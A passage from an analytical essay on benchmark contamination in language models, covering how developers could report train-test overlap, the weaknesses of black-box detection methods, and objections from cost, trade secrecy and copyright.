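Some cases fall between practice and leakage. Yang and colleagues found a training problem and a test problem in GSM8K that both ask for the combined ages of two people, with different names and numbers but the same solution. They leave open whether this is contamination. Under Angulo and colleagues' rule, it is not direct contamination, because keeping the test problem private would not have removed the training problem.

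The *GPT-4 Technical Report* is a useful example of how to report training on a benchmark's own training set. In it, OpenAI disclosed that it had mixed part of GSM8K's official training set into GPT-4's training data, and estimated an overlap of about 1% with the test set. It also advised readers to treat the score as something between a result on a fresh test and a result on one the model had trained for specifically, which is more helpful than the 1% figure.

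### What a usable report would contain

Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields for each published score. One field gives results for subgroups of items, and another describes the software, number of attempts and computing budget behind the score. A third marks each of the five types of contamination as "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The last records whether anyone can generate fresh versions of the test.

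The form doesn't require an overlap percentage, and the Stanford proposal doesn't ask about the types that an overlap search can't find. A good report would combine them. For an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Published score | 80% |
| Method | 13-grams, with questions and answers searched separately |
| Data searched | All pretraining and fine-tuning data |
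| Items with any match | 12% |
| Items with at least 80% of tokens matching in both question and answer | 4% |
| Score on the 880 items with no match | 79% (95% interval: 76.3% to 81.7%) |
| Reworded or translated copies | Unknown: not assessed |
| Public sources of the items | Unknown: not assessed |
| Events after the items were written | Not applicable |
| Practice on similar problems | Yes, including the benchmark's own training set |
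| Access to answers during the test | No web access, and staff reviewed the model's actions |

Giving both a broad and a narrow count lets readers see how much the definition matters. If exposure never lowers a score and the search missed nothing, the model's accuracy on unseen items is between 77.3% and 80% with an overlap of 12%, and between 79.2% and 80% with an overlap of 4%, leaving sampling error aside. The choice of count therefore matters little here. The clean-subset score is consistent with both ranges, but the unknown entries mean the search could have missed some overlap.

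Allowing "unknown" as an answer makes it easier to be honest, and Angulo and colleagues ask anyone who gives it to say whether the information is unverifiable, unassessed or confidential. An outside tester often can't verify a commercial model's training data. A developer can seldom give that reason for data it collected itself, so if it answers "unknown", it usually either didn't look or won't say. Readers should treat those two cases differently.

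Developers might write "unknown" everywhere, and the form's software warns about such records but accepts them. A developer can't meet the Stanford criteria by writing "unknown" in place of a number. It would make sense to require a number for copied test items, which any developer can search for, and accept "unknown" for the rest.

An entry of "controlled" can mislead readers, which is as much a problem as an unhelpful "unknown". In one of Angulo and colleagues' worked examples, from clinical genomics, the tester marked acquired contamination as "controlled" after switching off network access and reading through the model's actions. But nobody had independently monitored whether the isolation held, so under the form's own rules the entry should have been "unknown".

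### Whether a flawed figure is worse than none

Suppose a developer trained a model on the reworded MMLU questions from the experiment by Yang and colleagues, then followed the Stanford proposal exactly. The developer's n-gram search would find no matches, so the reported overlap would be 0%. With no items to remove, the clean-subset score would still be 85.9%, about 31 points higher than the model scored before it saw the reworded questions. The overlap report would wrongly reassure a reader who might otherwise have doubted such a high score from such a small model.

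Zhang and colleagues accept that n-gram searches miss paraphrases, summaries and translations. They reply that they set a minimum requirement without prescribing a method, and that current methods are still useful. They hope wider reporting will improve the methods. They compare this to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose and which they believe has made developers more open.

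This is a good answer to the complaint that no method is ready to become compulsory, but a weaker one to the worry about false assurance, since readers may be misled long before the methods improve. Letting developers choose also lets them pick whichever method finds the least overlap. Meta did the opposite with Llama 3.1, choosing thresholds that made the effect of contamination look as large as possible, but a company with a disappointing figure might not do the same.

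Still, the usual alternative to a flawed overlap figure is a score with no figure, which most readers already treat as evidence of ability. Learning that 40% of the test was in the training data would hardly mislead them more. The danger is confined to low figures, because a search can miss copies of the test, whereas finding one is good evidence that it was in the training data.

Developers could make low figures less misleading by measuring how much their search misses. They would prepare exact copies, paraphrases and translations of a sample of test items, and report what share of each the search recognises. Yang and colleagues did essentially this with their 200 pairs. The test requires no access to the training data and takes very little work compared with searching several terabytes. A developer could then report "We found no copies, using a search that recognises none of our paraphrases",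 which readers are much less likely to misread than "0%".

No reporting format can prevent a dishonest developer from choosing easy paraphrases or leaving out part of its data. Angulo and colleagues make a related point about their own form, which has five places where developers can write "controlled" without evidence. They think a disclosure standard that had become a ritual would be worse than none. This risk is a reason to ask for more than the Stanford minimum, at least a list of the data searched and the share of reworded items the search can catch, but it doesn't justify developers withholding the figures they have.

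## Why outsiders cannot reliably supply the figure

Readers who distrust developers' own overlap figures might prefer to get them from somebody else, but the argument's fourth premise is that only the developer can measure overlap. This is false for a few models, such as OLMo, whose training data anyone can download and search. For the rest, outsiders have to question the model and infer from its behaviour what its training data contained, which is known as black-box detection. The premise holds for those models if black-box detection is too unreliable to replace a count.

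### Three ways to test a model's memory

One way outsiders can check for overlap is to give a model the start of a test item and ask for the rest. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, naming the benchmark in the prompt. One item in WNLI, a test of pronoun understanding, describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and adds, "It waited at the top." Asked for the next sentence in the benchmark, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top," which matches the original exactly. When the prompt didn't name the benchmark, GPT-4 wrote a different, longer sentence.

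Golchin and Surdeanu test a model on ten items from each part of a benchmark, and count the whole part as contaminated if the model reproduces one item exactly or two almost exactly. Their best version, in which GPT-4 grades the completions, agreed with human experts in 92% to 100% of cases. The experts had not seen OpenAI's training data either, so this mainly shows that GPT-4 grades completions much as people do. In a stronger check, they deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on three datasets, and the method detected all three. But the method gives only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't show how much of the benchmark the model has seen.

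A model may have learned from a text without being able to recite it. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith et al., 2023) therefore presents a test, Min-K% Prob, that uses the probability a model gives each token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it. A new text usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities, and a text from the training data tends to contain fewer. The test averages the log probabilities of the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text.

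The method was tested on passages from Wikipedia articles, some old enough to be in the models' training data and others too recent. Its average AUC was 0.72, meaning it ranked a seen passage above an unseen one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection was easier with larger models and longer texts, and harder when the training set was larger or contained the text fewer times. Benchmarks are therefore a difficult case, because most test questions are short and current training sets are enormous.

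*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on the order of a benchmark's questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the benchmark file should not tend to assign it a higher probability than other orders. The auditor divides the file into blocks, shuffles the questions within each block many times, and compares the model's probability for the published order with its average for the shuffled ones. If the probability for the published order is higher by more than chance would explain, the model has very probably seen the file. The auditor can set the risk of a false positive in advance, at 5% for example.

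The method is less reliable for ruling out contamination. Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The method detected all seven that appeared at least ten times but none of the three that appeared once, and further experiments put the threshold at around four copies. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four copies were enough to inflate multiple-choice scores considerably.

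The method also needs a word-for-word copy of the file in its published order, and that order isn't always arbitrary. The method flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 parts for two models that could not have seen them, because one had trained only on medical papers and the other was older than the benchmark.

### How often detectors are right

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three newer methods in 335 trials on 25 models, using cases where they knew what the model had trained on. The methods were right in 201 trials, or 60%.

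One of them, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several weak signs of memorization across many items. It compares the suspect items with similar ones the model is known not to have seen, so it depends on the two sets being alike. OLMo 2's developer trained it on GSM8K's training questions, but not on those of MMLU or DROP. The method correctly flagged GSM8K, but it also wrongly flagged MMLU and DROP for all three sizes of the model, probably because their training questions differ from their test questions in difficulty or style.

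Post-Hoc Dataset Inference avoids the need for unseen items by having a small model write imitations of benchmark items. A benchmark contains too little text to train the small model well, so a simple classifier could easily tell the imitations from the real items, regardless of what the audited model had seen. In one set of trials, the method was right 12 times out of 32. When the small model could learn from far more text, the method was right 23 times.

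The last method, CoDeC, measures whether showing the model another item from the same benchmark makes it more confident about the item being tested. The extra item should raise confidence if the benchmark is new to the model, and have little effect or lower it otherwise. CoDeC distinguished a model's main training sources from unrelated tests, but it gave almost the same score to the training and test portions of a single dataset. Auditors often need to tell those two portions apart, because many developers openly train on a benchmark's training questions.

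The 60% success rate may even overstate how well these methods work. In the OLMo 2 trials, someone who always answered "not trained on this" would have been right 15 times out of 18. LLM Dataset Inference was right 12 times and CoDeC 9. Zarzecki and colleagues mostly used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. They conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace a transparent record of the training data.

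Leading commercial models are even harder to check, because most detectors need the probabilities that a model gives to words, and companies increasingly withhold them. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea behind CoDeC to work from a model's text output alone. They ask a model for the next word of a document, with and without extracts from similar documents in the prompt, and record whether the extracts turn a wrong guess into a right one or the reverse. On 11 open models, the method had an AUC of 0.95 for telling seen collections of text from unseen ones, compared with 0.60 for Min-K% Prob.

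Lau and colleagues then queried five leading models through public APIs. The audit did not work on Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document and gave the right next word only about 1% of the time. With Kimi-K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts the models had probably seen scored close to texts from 2026. The problem may well grow, because the extracts can change little when a model already guesses nearly every word correctly. The method also requires a feature that lets users write the start of the model's answer, which some companies have withdrawn from their newer models.

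All this assumes that the developer isn't trying to hide anything. Outside detection is weakest against developers who are, and those are the developers readers have most reason to check. Oren and colleagues expect their method to work on test data that entered the training data by accident, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer could train its model not to reveal what it was trained on. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites research showing that several published detectors are easy to evade.

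### How much overlap an audit can miss

A detector may find no evidence of contamination because the benchmark is clean or because the detector is too weak to find it. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) calculates how much overlap an audit could have detected.

Suppose that a detector gives each test item a score, such as its Min-K% average. The detector's efficacy, *e*, is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen ones:

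*e* = |mean of seen − mean of unseen| / standard deviation of unseen

If the model has seen a share *a* of the benchmark's *m* items, the average score for the whole benchmark shifts by *ae* standard deviations. Chance typically shifts it by 1/√*m*, so the signal is *ae*√*m* times as large as the noise. For an audit to catch the overlap 80% of the time, while accusing clean models only 5% of the time, that ratio must be about 2.486. The smallest share of seen items that it can reliably detect is therefore

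*a* ≈ 2.486 / (*e*√*m*)

With *e* = 0.5 and *m* = 500, this is 2.486 / (0.5 × 22.36), or about 22%. The model would need to have seen 111 of the 500 items for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the overlap. The table applies the same formula to four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 97% | 39% | 19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 56% | 22% | 11% |
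| GSM8K | 1,319 | 34% | 14% | 7% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 10% | 4% | 2% |

These values of *e* are realistic. In one experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on 200 benchmark questions, repeating each four times. Exact copies shifted a common detector score by about 1.0 standard deviations and paraphrases by 0.7. Training on the answers without the questions had no measurable effect on the score. If *e* is zero for this kind of training, the detector could not reveal it on a benchmark of any size.

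The formula is an approximation, and Shihab and colleagues found that it is miscalibrated when *m* is small. They used it to calculate how many items an audit would need for an 80% chance of detection in nine combinations of model and text. The result was too low every time, and the real chance of detection with that many items was between 1% and 74%. In the worst case the formula gave 22 items, with which the audit almost never detected anything. Simulating the actual test gave much safer estimates of the number needed.

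The approximation should be better with 500 items, but 22% is still probably too low because it is based on an unlimited supply of unseen items for comparison. If the auditor has only 500 unseen items, the smallest detectable share rises to 31%.

For a closed model, an outsider usually can't calculate even this much. Estimating *e* requires some items that the model has certainly seen and comparable ones that it has not, and generally only the developer knows which are which. Shihab and colleagues devised a guaranteed minimum for the share of seen items, which is the closest an outsider could come to an overlap figure. With 512 items, this minimum never rose above zero. They estimate that certifying an overlap of 10% to 20% would take groups of about 3,500 to 79,000 items, more than most benchmarks contain.

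### What "no evidence of contamination" means

Suppose again that *e* is 0.5 and the benchmark has 500 items. By the same approximation, the audit would miss an overlap of 10% about 70% of the time, and 95% of the time it would clear a benchmark that had no overlap. If a reader thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand, a finding of "no evidence" should raise the chance that the benchmark is clean from 50% to only about 58%. The audit would almost always detect an overlap of 40%, so the finding is still evidence against heavy exposure.

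A negative result is therefore more useful when auditors also report what their test could have detected. Oren and colleagues do this for their tests of public models, which mostly found no evidence of contamination. They say the models are unlikely to have seen most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times, and add that a negative result is not direct evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

A negative result may also rule out less than readers suppose. Opoku and Banahene compared models' accuracy on published questions with their accuracy on private rewordings, and found no sign in five open models that the published wording helped. They then trained four models on the published wording of 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording, but also by 19 points on paraphrases that were not used in the training. Comparing the two would reveal only the 6-point difference. They estimate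 that such an audit misses 76% of the effect, though the true share could be as low as half.

This weakens the evidence that contamination rarely changes rankings. Xiao and Cheng based that conclusion largely on comparing original questions with paraphrases, so they may have missed much of the effect.

Positive results are more informative. When OpenAI found that rival companies' models could recite solutions from SWE-bench Verified, it had good evidence of exposure without seeing anyone else's training data. Outsiders can sometimes show that overlap exists, but the proposal is to publish how much there is. The fourth premise is right that outsiders cannot reliably supply that figure for models with private training data, unless the developer lets someone else examine the data.

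### Private tests

Readers would not need the figure if developers cited only tests that no model had seen. The simplest way to keep a test unseen is to keep it private, as the data company Scale AI does with its SEAL tests. If the questions never appear online, no web crawler can collect them, and readers don't have to rely on a developer's search or a statistical detector.

Keeping a test secret protects it only partly, because the owner usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers to run it. Sculley and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, treating the test as leaked once that happens. Even if the test stays secret, a model may have trained on the public sources of its questions. Readers also have to trust the owner about the test's quality unless an independent reviewer can see it.

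*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., ICML 2026) found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 were highly saturated. However, only four of the 60 were private, so the study could have missed a considerable difference.

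Saturation is also different from contamination. The best models may have similar scores because they have all mastered the task, which can happen on a test that has never leaked. The study gives reason to doubt that secrecy makes a benchmark last longer, but it is not evidence that scores on private tests are inflated. The best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and number of items, with larger benchmarks less prone to saturation.

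### New and refreshed tests

A developer can't have trained a model on a question that nobody had written yet. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, therefore regularly add new questions. If the new questions match the old ones in difficulty, as GSM1k's did, readers don't need an overlap figure for the old ones.

A new test keeps this advantage only until developers train their next models. Even while the test is new, readers need developers to disclose when a model's training data ends, and not all developers do. Lau and colleagues used texts from 2026 as examples of unseen material, but could not rule out that Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been trained on some of them, because the models' developers had not published a cutoff date.

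Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it seems a poor substitute. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2025 comparison of twenty ways to update a benchmark. None of the methods that preserved the questions' meaning made benchmarks consistently more resistant to contamination.

New tests can also have faults that take time to find. OpenAI had recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic programming tasks taken from the history of public and private software projects. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

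OpenAI then audited the tasks. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and experienced software engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones. Some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements that the tests enforced. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

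The audit covered faulty tasks, not contamination, so it does not show that models had seen the answers. But it does make the best score, 80.3%, harder to explain. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers', so at least 7.7 points of the best score by the first count, or 14.4 by the second, must have come from broken tasks.

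Tests that accept incomplete solutions could account for some of those points, although OpenAI's reviewers found this to be the main fault in only 4.1% to 9.4% of the tasks. Models may also have guessed the missing requirements, or remembered them from the original software as they did with SWE-bench Verified. An overlap figure would help readers choose among these explanations.

### Canary strings

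The designers of a public test can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks each file as test material. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the practice. Adding the string takes almost no effort, and developers acting in good faith can then search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it, which is much simpler than searching for every question. Outsiders can also use the string to check a model, because a model that can produce it has probably trained on something that contained it.

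A canary string protects only the copies of a test that contain it. Zhang and colleagues note that many tests have no canary string and that the string is easily lost when people repost the questions. The articles or exams a designer took the questions from don't contain it either. A model may also have learned the string without having been trained on the test, because people quote canary strings when discussing them.

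Developers also choose whether to filter out documents that contain a canary string, and readers can't see whether they did. A canary string is therefore more useful as part of an overlap report than as a replacement for one. In the report, a developer could state which strings it searched for and how many documents it removed.

Opoku and Banahene mention a stronger version called DyePack, in which designers plant randomised markers in a benchmark before releasing it. The markers can provide better evidence that a model trained on the test, but they can't help with benchmarks that are already public.

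### Competitions

Sculley and colleagues make the most ambitious case for replacing fixed benchmarks with AI competitions, in which independent teams attempt the same new task during a limited period and are ranked by an objective measure. If the organisers set a new task each time, a leak of the old one matters much less because nobody will use it again. Organisers also have long experience of people trying to cheat. Most of the group worked at Kaggle, a company that runs such competitions, so they have both relevant expertise and an interest in the conclusion.

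Researchers can repeat each other's tests on a fixed benchmark, but anyone who reuses a competition's questions can no longer assume that models haven't seen them. Sculley and colleagues would give up that reproducibility for results that people can trust. They want researchers to repeat the procedure instead of the test, and to combine the results of many competitions, as medical researchers combine clinical trials.

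Competitions can leak too, as Sculley and colleagues' own examples show. In one contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of the correct answers, so teams could work out the answers from the timestamps. In another, on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described and graphed the hidden test data. They write that each competition "has more ways to go wrong than to go right". Still, open scrutiny by thousands of competitors makes such leaks more likely to be found.

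Even a perfectly run competition could not fully replace fixed benchmarks. A company choosing between a new model and one from last year wants their scores on the same test, but the two models may never have entered the same competition. Developers can also stay out, and a developer whose model has an impressive score on a public benchmark has little reason to risk a worse result. A competition might show that a model is weaker than its published score suggested, but it would not show whether overlap was the reason.

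## The objections from cost and confidentiality

The fifth premise is that developers can measure overlap at an acceptable cost and without revealing their training data. Sceptics can dispute either point, because training sets run to many terabytes and companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep them private.

### Why searching is slow and counting is fast

A thorough check compares every test item with the whole training set. The Institute of Foundation Models trained four of its open models on 22 trillion tokens, according to its report *K2-Horizon* (2026). That is roughly 75 terabytes of text, and software has to search all of it to be sure of finding a question that appears on a single web page.

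The search's output is tiny by comparison. The institute removed 197,149 matches after its search, each pairing one training document with one test item. A laptop can sort and count a list of that length in seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the search as the step that takes heavy computation and the aggregation as one that takes little. Once a developer has a result for each item, it can recalculate the benchmark's percentage with a different threshold without searching the training data again.

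Developers can search for overlap in two ways. The first is to read through the training data once with the tests held in memory, as the Stanford script does. AI2, a non-profit institute that develops the Olmo models, speeds this up with a free program called decon, which it describes in *Olmo 3* (2025). Decon looks up only a sample of the n-grams in each training document, taken at regular intervals. Nearly all of them are absent from the tests, so the program moves on immediately. When it finds a match, it checks the text on either side and scores the whole matching passage, giving rare phrases more weight than common ones.

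The alternative is to index the training data, much as a book's index lists the pages on which a word occurs. Building the index takes a long time, but afterwards the software can look up a phrase without rereading the text. *Infini-gram* (2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens at seven bytes per token, for a total of 35 terabytes. *Infini-gram mini* shrinks the index to 44% of the size of the text, but its lookups are slower. Lookups in either index need only ordinary processors and disks, rather than the expensive chips that developers need for training.

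### What a search costs

*Infini-gram mini* reports indexing 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors. With 75 such machines, the job would have taken 19 hours. The paper gives no price, but AI2 paid about $11,300 for 1,030 hours on cloud machines with the same number of processors, or about $11 an hour. The table applies that rate to the indexing times.

| Text | Size | Machine-days | Cost at $11 an hour |
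|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1.3 TB | 1.3 | about $350 |
| DCLM-baseline, a public training set | 17 TB | 12.6 | about $3,300 |
| Three web crawls from early 2025 | 28 TB | 36 | about $9,500 |
| All of the above | 46 TB | 50 | about $13,000 |
| All of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | about 1,000 TB | 1,200 (estimate) | about $317,000 |

These figures are rough, since the indexing machines had two terabytes of memory and may cost more to rent, and storing the index costs extra. Still, AI2 values the computing time for its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, and $13,000 is about half a percent of that. The 46 terabytes is also more than twice the text that model was trained on. Companies with the leading commercial models don't say how much data they use, but the last row is probably a generous allowance for the web text in their training data.

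Developers also make many passes over their data already. AI2 spent its $11,300 filtering 252.6 billion web documents to remove pages that were too short, too repetitive or not in English. About 38.7 billion remained, and removing duplicates cut those to 9.7 billion. An overlap search would be one more pass, over only those 9.7 billion documents.

A developer can save money by searching just the training data where overlap matters most. AI2 used decon only on the data for later stages of training, because experiments such as those by Bordt and colleagues suggest that models best retain data used near the end of training. The main dataset for these stages had 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the amount used in pretraining.

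Developers can also cut costs by searching only a sample of the training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several training sets and searched only a tenth of one of them, about 230 billion tokens, for MMLU questions. That is enough to estimate what share of the training documents contain test material, but it understates the share of test items that appear somewhere in the data. If copies are scattered at random, a one-tenth sample has a 10% chance of including an item that appears once in the full data, 65% if it appears ten times and 99% if it appears 44 times. Items with few copies usually affect scores least, so the result would still be useful if the developer stated the size of the sample.

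All these prices are for finding copied text. Searching for paraphrases costs more, because a model has to process each document to represent its meaning. The objection from computing time therefore has some force against a demand that developers search an entire training set for paraphrases, but little against the Stanford proposal, which lets them choose a cheaper method.

### Repeating the search

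A developer could reply that the main expense is repeating the search. Companies release new models every few months, researchers publish new benchmarks constantly, and a search doesn't cover benchmarks released after it. A single-pass program like decon has to read the whole training set again for each new benchmark.

One search can cover many benchmarks and several models. The Institute of Foundation Models searched its data for 208 benchmarks at once, although it reported results on only 18. Four of its models shared the same pretraining data, so one search covered all four. Developers that fine-tune a model need to search only the new data, which is usually much smaller.

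With an index, later checks take even less computing. At the speeds measured in *Infini-gram mini*, looking up 50 strings from each of 1,000 questions would take less than a day, even one string at a time. AI2 keeps a permanent index of its models' training data so users can trace a model's answer back to similar passages while they wait. According to *OLMoTrace* (2025), the service runs on two machines with 64 virtual processors each.

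Developers can also share the work, since many train partly on the same public datasets. *Infini-gram mini* labels 27.7% of a 1,000-question sample of MMLU as dirty (at least 80% matching) in DCLM-baseline. A developer that trained on DCLM-baseline could use this result and search only the rest of its data. It would need a list of the questions that matched to combine the two results into one figure, so public searches are more useful when they include such lists.

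Requiring overlap figures only for cited benchmarks also limits the work. *MixtureVitae* (2025) measures the overlap between its public training set and every benchmark on which it reports results, so the rule is workable at least for a research project. A company that cites dozens of benchmarks has more to check, but it chose to make that many claims.

### Staff time and missing records

Engineers' time may be a bigger cost than computing. Benchmarks come in many formats, and a search that handles one of them wrongly can miss a test that is in the training data. The first version of decon missed SQuAD because of an error in preparing the data. It also mishandled DROP, whose short questions refer to a long passage. AI2 fixed this by scoring the question, answer and passage separately. For multiple-choice tests, it had to match the full text of the answers instead of the letters A to D. Its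 staff also read many matches to decide how strict the program should be.

The Institute of Foundation Models reused decon but still had to prepare 208 benchmarks and look at the results for each benchmark and each dataset. Neither institute says how many hours this took. The work could plausibly delay a release at a company with only a few engineers.

Most of this work has to be done only once, however, and AI2 has published its program and settings. *FLUX* (2026) ran decon on about 62 million documents (60 billion tokens) and removed 243 documents that overlapped with nine benchmarks. A developer starting today would mainly have to prepare its own data and any benchmarks that the existing tools don't cover.

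Missing records are a more serious problem, because a developer can't search data that it has deleted or can't identify. This may be impossible to fix for an existing model, however much the developer spends. It is a reason to keep better records for models still in development, which would also help the developer find out why those models behave as they do.

### Measuring overlap is cheaper than removing it

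OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 in 2020 shows how much more it can cost to retrain a model than to measure overlap. The company tried to remove test material from the training data, but a bug in its filter left some overlaps in place. OpenAI decided that retraining the model would be too expensive, so it estimated the effect of the overlap by comparing the model's scores on full benchmarks with its scores on clean subsets.

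The Stanford proposal calls only for developers to measure train-test overlap, as OpenAI did for a model it could not afford to retrain. Developers who misread the proposal as a demand for clean training data will naturally think they can't afford it.

The episode also shows the risk of assuming zero overlap when a developer has filtered its data, as Zhang and colleagues allow. If OpenAI had relied on its filter, it would have wrongly reported no overlap. A second search after filtering would catch such errors. It can also show that filtering is incomplete. When the Institute of Foundation Models compiled its figures, it was still filtering two of its collections, which contained another 12,616 matches.

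Measuring how much the overlap changed a score can cost far more than finding the overlap. AI2 measured the effect by running one stage of training twice, with and without the test material. On its 32-billion-parameter model, a run of that length takes at most a day and a half on 512 specialised chips, and so costs at most about $37,000 at AI2's price of $2 per chip-hour. Scores on DROP and SQuAD were lower without the test material, perhaps partly because AI2 had also removed legitimate training examples from the same benchmarks. The GSM8K score was higher with the cleaned data, even though decon had found the complete test in the original data. Such experiments are valuable, but the proposal doesn't require them.

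### Trade secrets, licences and personal data

A company's choice of training data can be a valuable secret. The Institute of Foundation Models compared three ways of mixing the same sources for a model with about 31 billion parameters. It predicted average scores over 13 benchmarks of 57.4 for the best mix and 55.1 for the worst. It also predicted that the mix that did best in small experiments would do worst at full size. A rival that knew the final mix could skip much of this research.

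Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold training data, but a poor reason to withhold an overlap figure, which reveals very little about how a company trained its model. A rival that learned a company's data contained 12% of a public mathematics test would still not know how much web text, code or synthetic data the company used, or in what order. At most, heavy overlap with a test drawn from an obscure source would suggest that the company had found that source.

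Licences can likewise make it difficult to release data. AI2 wanted to use several mathematics and programming datasets generated by Meta's Llama models. Llama's licence would have required any model trained on them to include "Llama" in its name, so AI2 generated replacements with another company's models. A commercial developer with thousands of sources may have agreements that forbid it from sharing the data.

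Such terms do not necessarily prevent the developer from searching the data for test questions. The Institute of Foundation Models, for example, does not redistribute its multilingual data but included it in its overlap search. An agreement could in principle forbid a company to reveal anything about the data, even a count, but a single overlap percentage for all the company's sources would not show which of them contained the test questions.

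Web text also contains names, addresses and private messages. If a developer published all its training data, people could search it for information about one another, and withdrawing it later would not remove the copies. This is a strong argument against requiring every developer to do so. An overlap percentage for a whole benchmark usually identifies nobody. But if a benchmark consisted of social media posts and the overlap was 100%, anyone who had written one of the posts would know that the developer had it. Developers could give a broad range instead of an exact figure for the few benchmarks of this kind.

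### Copyright

Copyright is the hardest case. Authors and publishers have sued several AI developers for training on their work, and an overlap figure could help them show what a company used. A company may not want to publish that evidence even if it believes the law is on its side.

Ordinary benchmarks contain a lot of other people's writing. The matches that Zhang and colleagues found in the Pile included news articles, a line from a novel and song lyrics. Writer still published results showing at least some overlap with CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, which test whether a model can summarise news articles, and with NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts.

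A match does not prove that a company copied a publisher's own text. People quote articles and lyrics on other sites, and a 13-word match may be just a stock phrase. But if nearly all the full-length articles in a test matched almost word for word, quotation would be an unlikely explanation. A court would then learn something from the figure about the training data that the company had kept private.

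The risk is smaller for tests with purpose-written questions, such as GSM8K. A developer could also report overlap for only the questions and answers, leaving out the passages they refer to. That would omit some real overlap, but often the less important part. A model trained on a news article still has to summarise it, unless the training data also included the reference summary, which the model could repeat.

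### How the two-party protocol worked

Zhang and colleagues designed their original protocol so that a developer could report overlap without letting anyone else see its data. It has three steps:

1. An outside party publishes the tests, a script that searches training data for them, and another that combines the results.
2. The developer runs the search script on its own machines and sends the outside party the overlap figures for each test item.
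3. The outside party combines them into figures for each test and publishes only those.

The Stanford group acted as the outside party and used the tests in HELM, its own collection of benchmarks. Almost all the developers it dealt with were willing to send an overlap figure for each test item, as long as they did not have to identify the item or the matching words.

One developer was willing to share the matching n-grams themselves. Doing so reveals only that the training data also contained those words, since any matching n-gram is already in the public test. It also saved work, because the group could calculate new measures without asking the developer to run anything again. Another developer ran an early version of the script that recorded only whether an item had any match. The group was never able to repeat that run successfully with the later version, which suggests that getting the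 script right at the start can save considerable staff time.

If a developer reports that 120 of 1,000 items matched but withholds the item numbers, outsiders can't recalculate the score without those items and have to rely on the developer for the clean-subset score. A list of the matching items would reveal almost nothing sensitive for a set of mathematics problems, but for a set of news articles it would identify some of the articles in the training data. A sensible rule would be to publish the item numbers unless the items contain copyrighted or personal material.

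The current proposal no longer requires an outside party. The developer can do all three steps itself, publish the percentages, and keep even the item-level figures inside the company. This makes the proposal easier to accept, but it also means that nobody outside the company sees the results before publication.

### A book disguised as a test

An overlap percentage can reveal what a company trained on if an outsider chooses the test. Suppose a publisher suspects that a company trained on its novels. The publisher could submit 100 of them as a reading-comprehension test and ask for the overlap. A figure of 80% would mean that about 80 of the novels were in the training data. If the test contained only one novel, the figure would show whether the company had trained on that book.

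Hiding the novel among ordinary questions would not protect the company if it answered repeated requests. Somebody could submit 1,000 public questions, then resubmit them with one chapter of the novel added. If the number of overlapping items rose from 212 to 213, the chapter must have been in the data. Anyone could do the same with a private letter or a customer list.

The proposal covers only benchmarks that the developer cites, so a publisher cannot force it to disclose more overlap figures by inventing more tests. Before citing a benchmark, the developer can examine its contents and decide whether reporting the score is worth the disclosure.

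The original protocol gave less protection, because the Stanford group chose the tests, but it would have let readers compare every developer's figures on the same tests. Under the present rule, a developer can avoid publishing an awkward figure by leaving out the benchmark. The score must then be left out too, so readers are not misled about that benchmark, although they may get a selective picture of the model. Any future scheme with a common list of tests would need another safeguard, such as a public review of each test before it is added.

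### The cost of going first

The commercial objection would remain even if the search were free and the data held no secrets. Suppose two companies announce models that both score 80% on the same test, but only the first discloses that 30% of the test was in its training data. Critics can work out that the first model's accuracy on unseen problems may be as low as 71.4%. They can't make that calculation for the second model, although its overlap may be higher. Customers comparing the announcements may well choose the second company.

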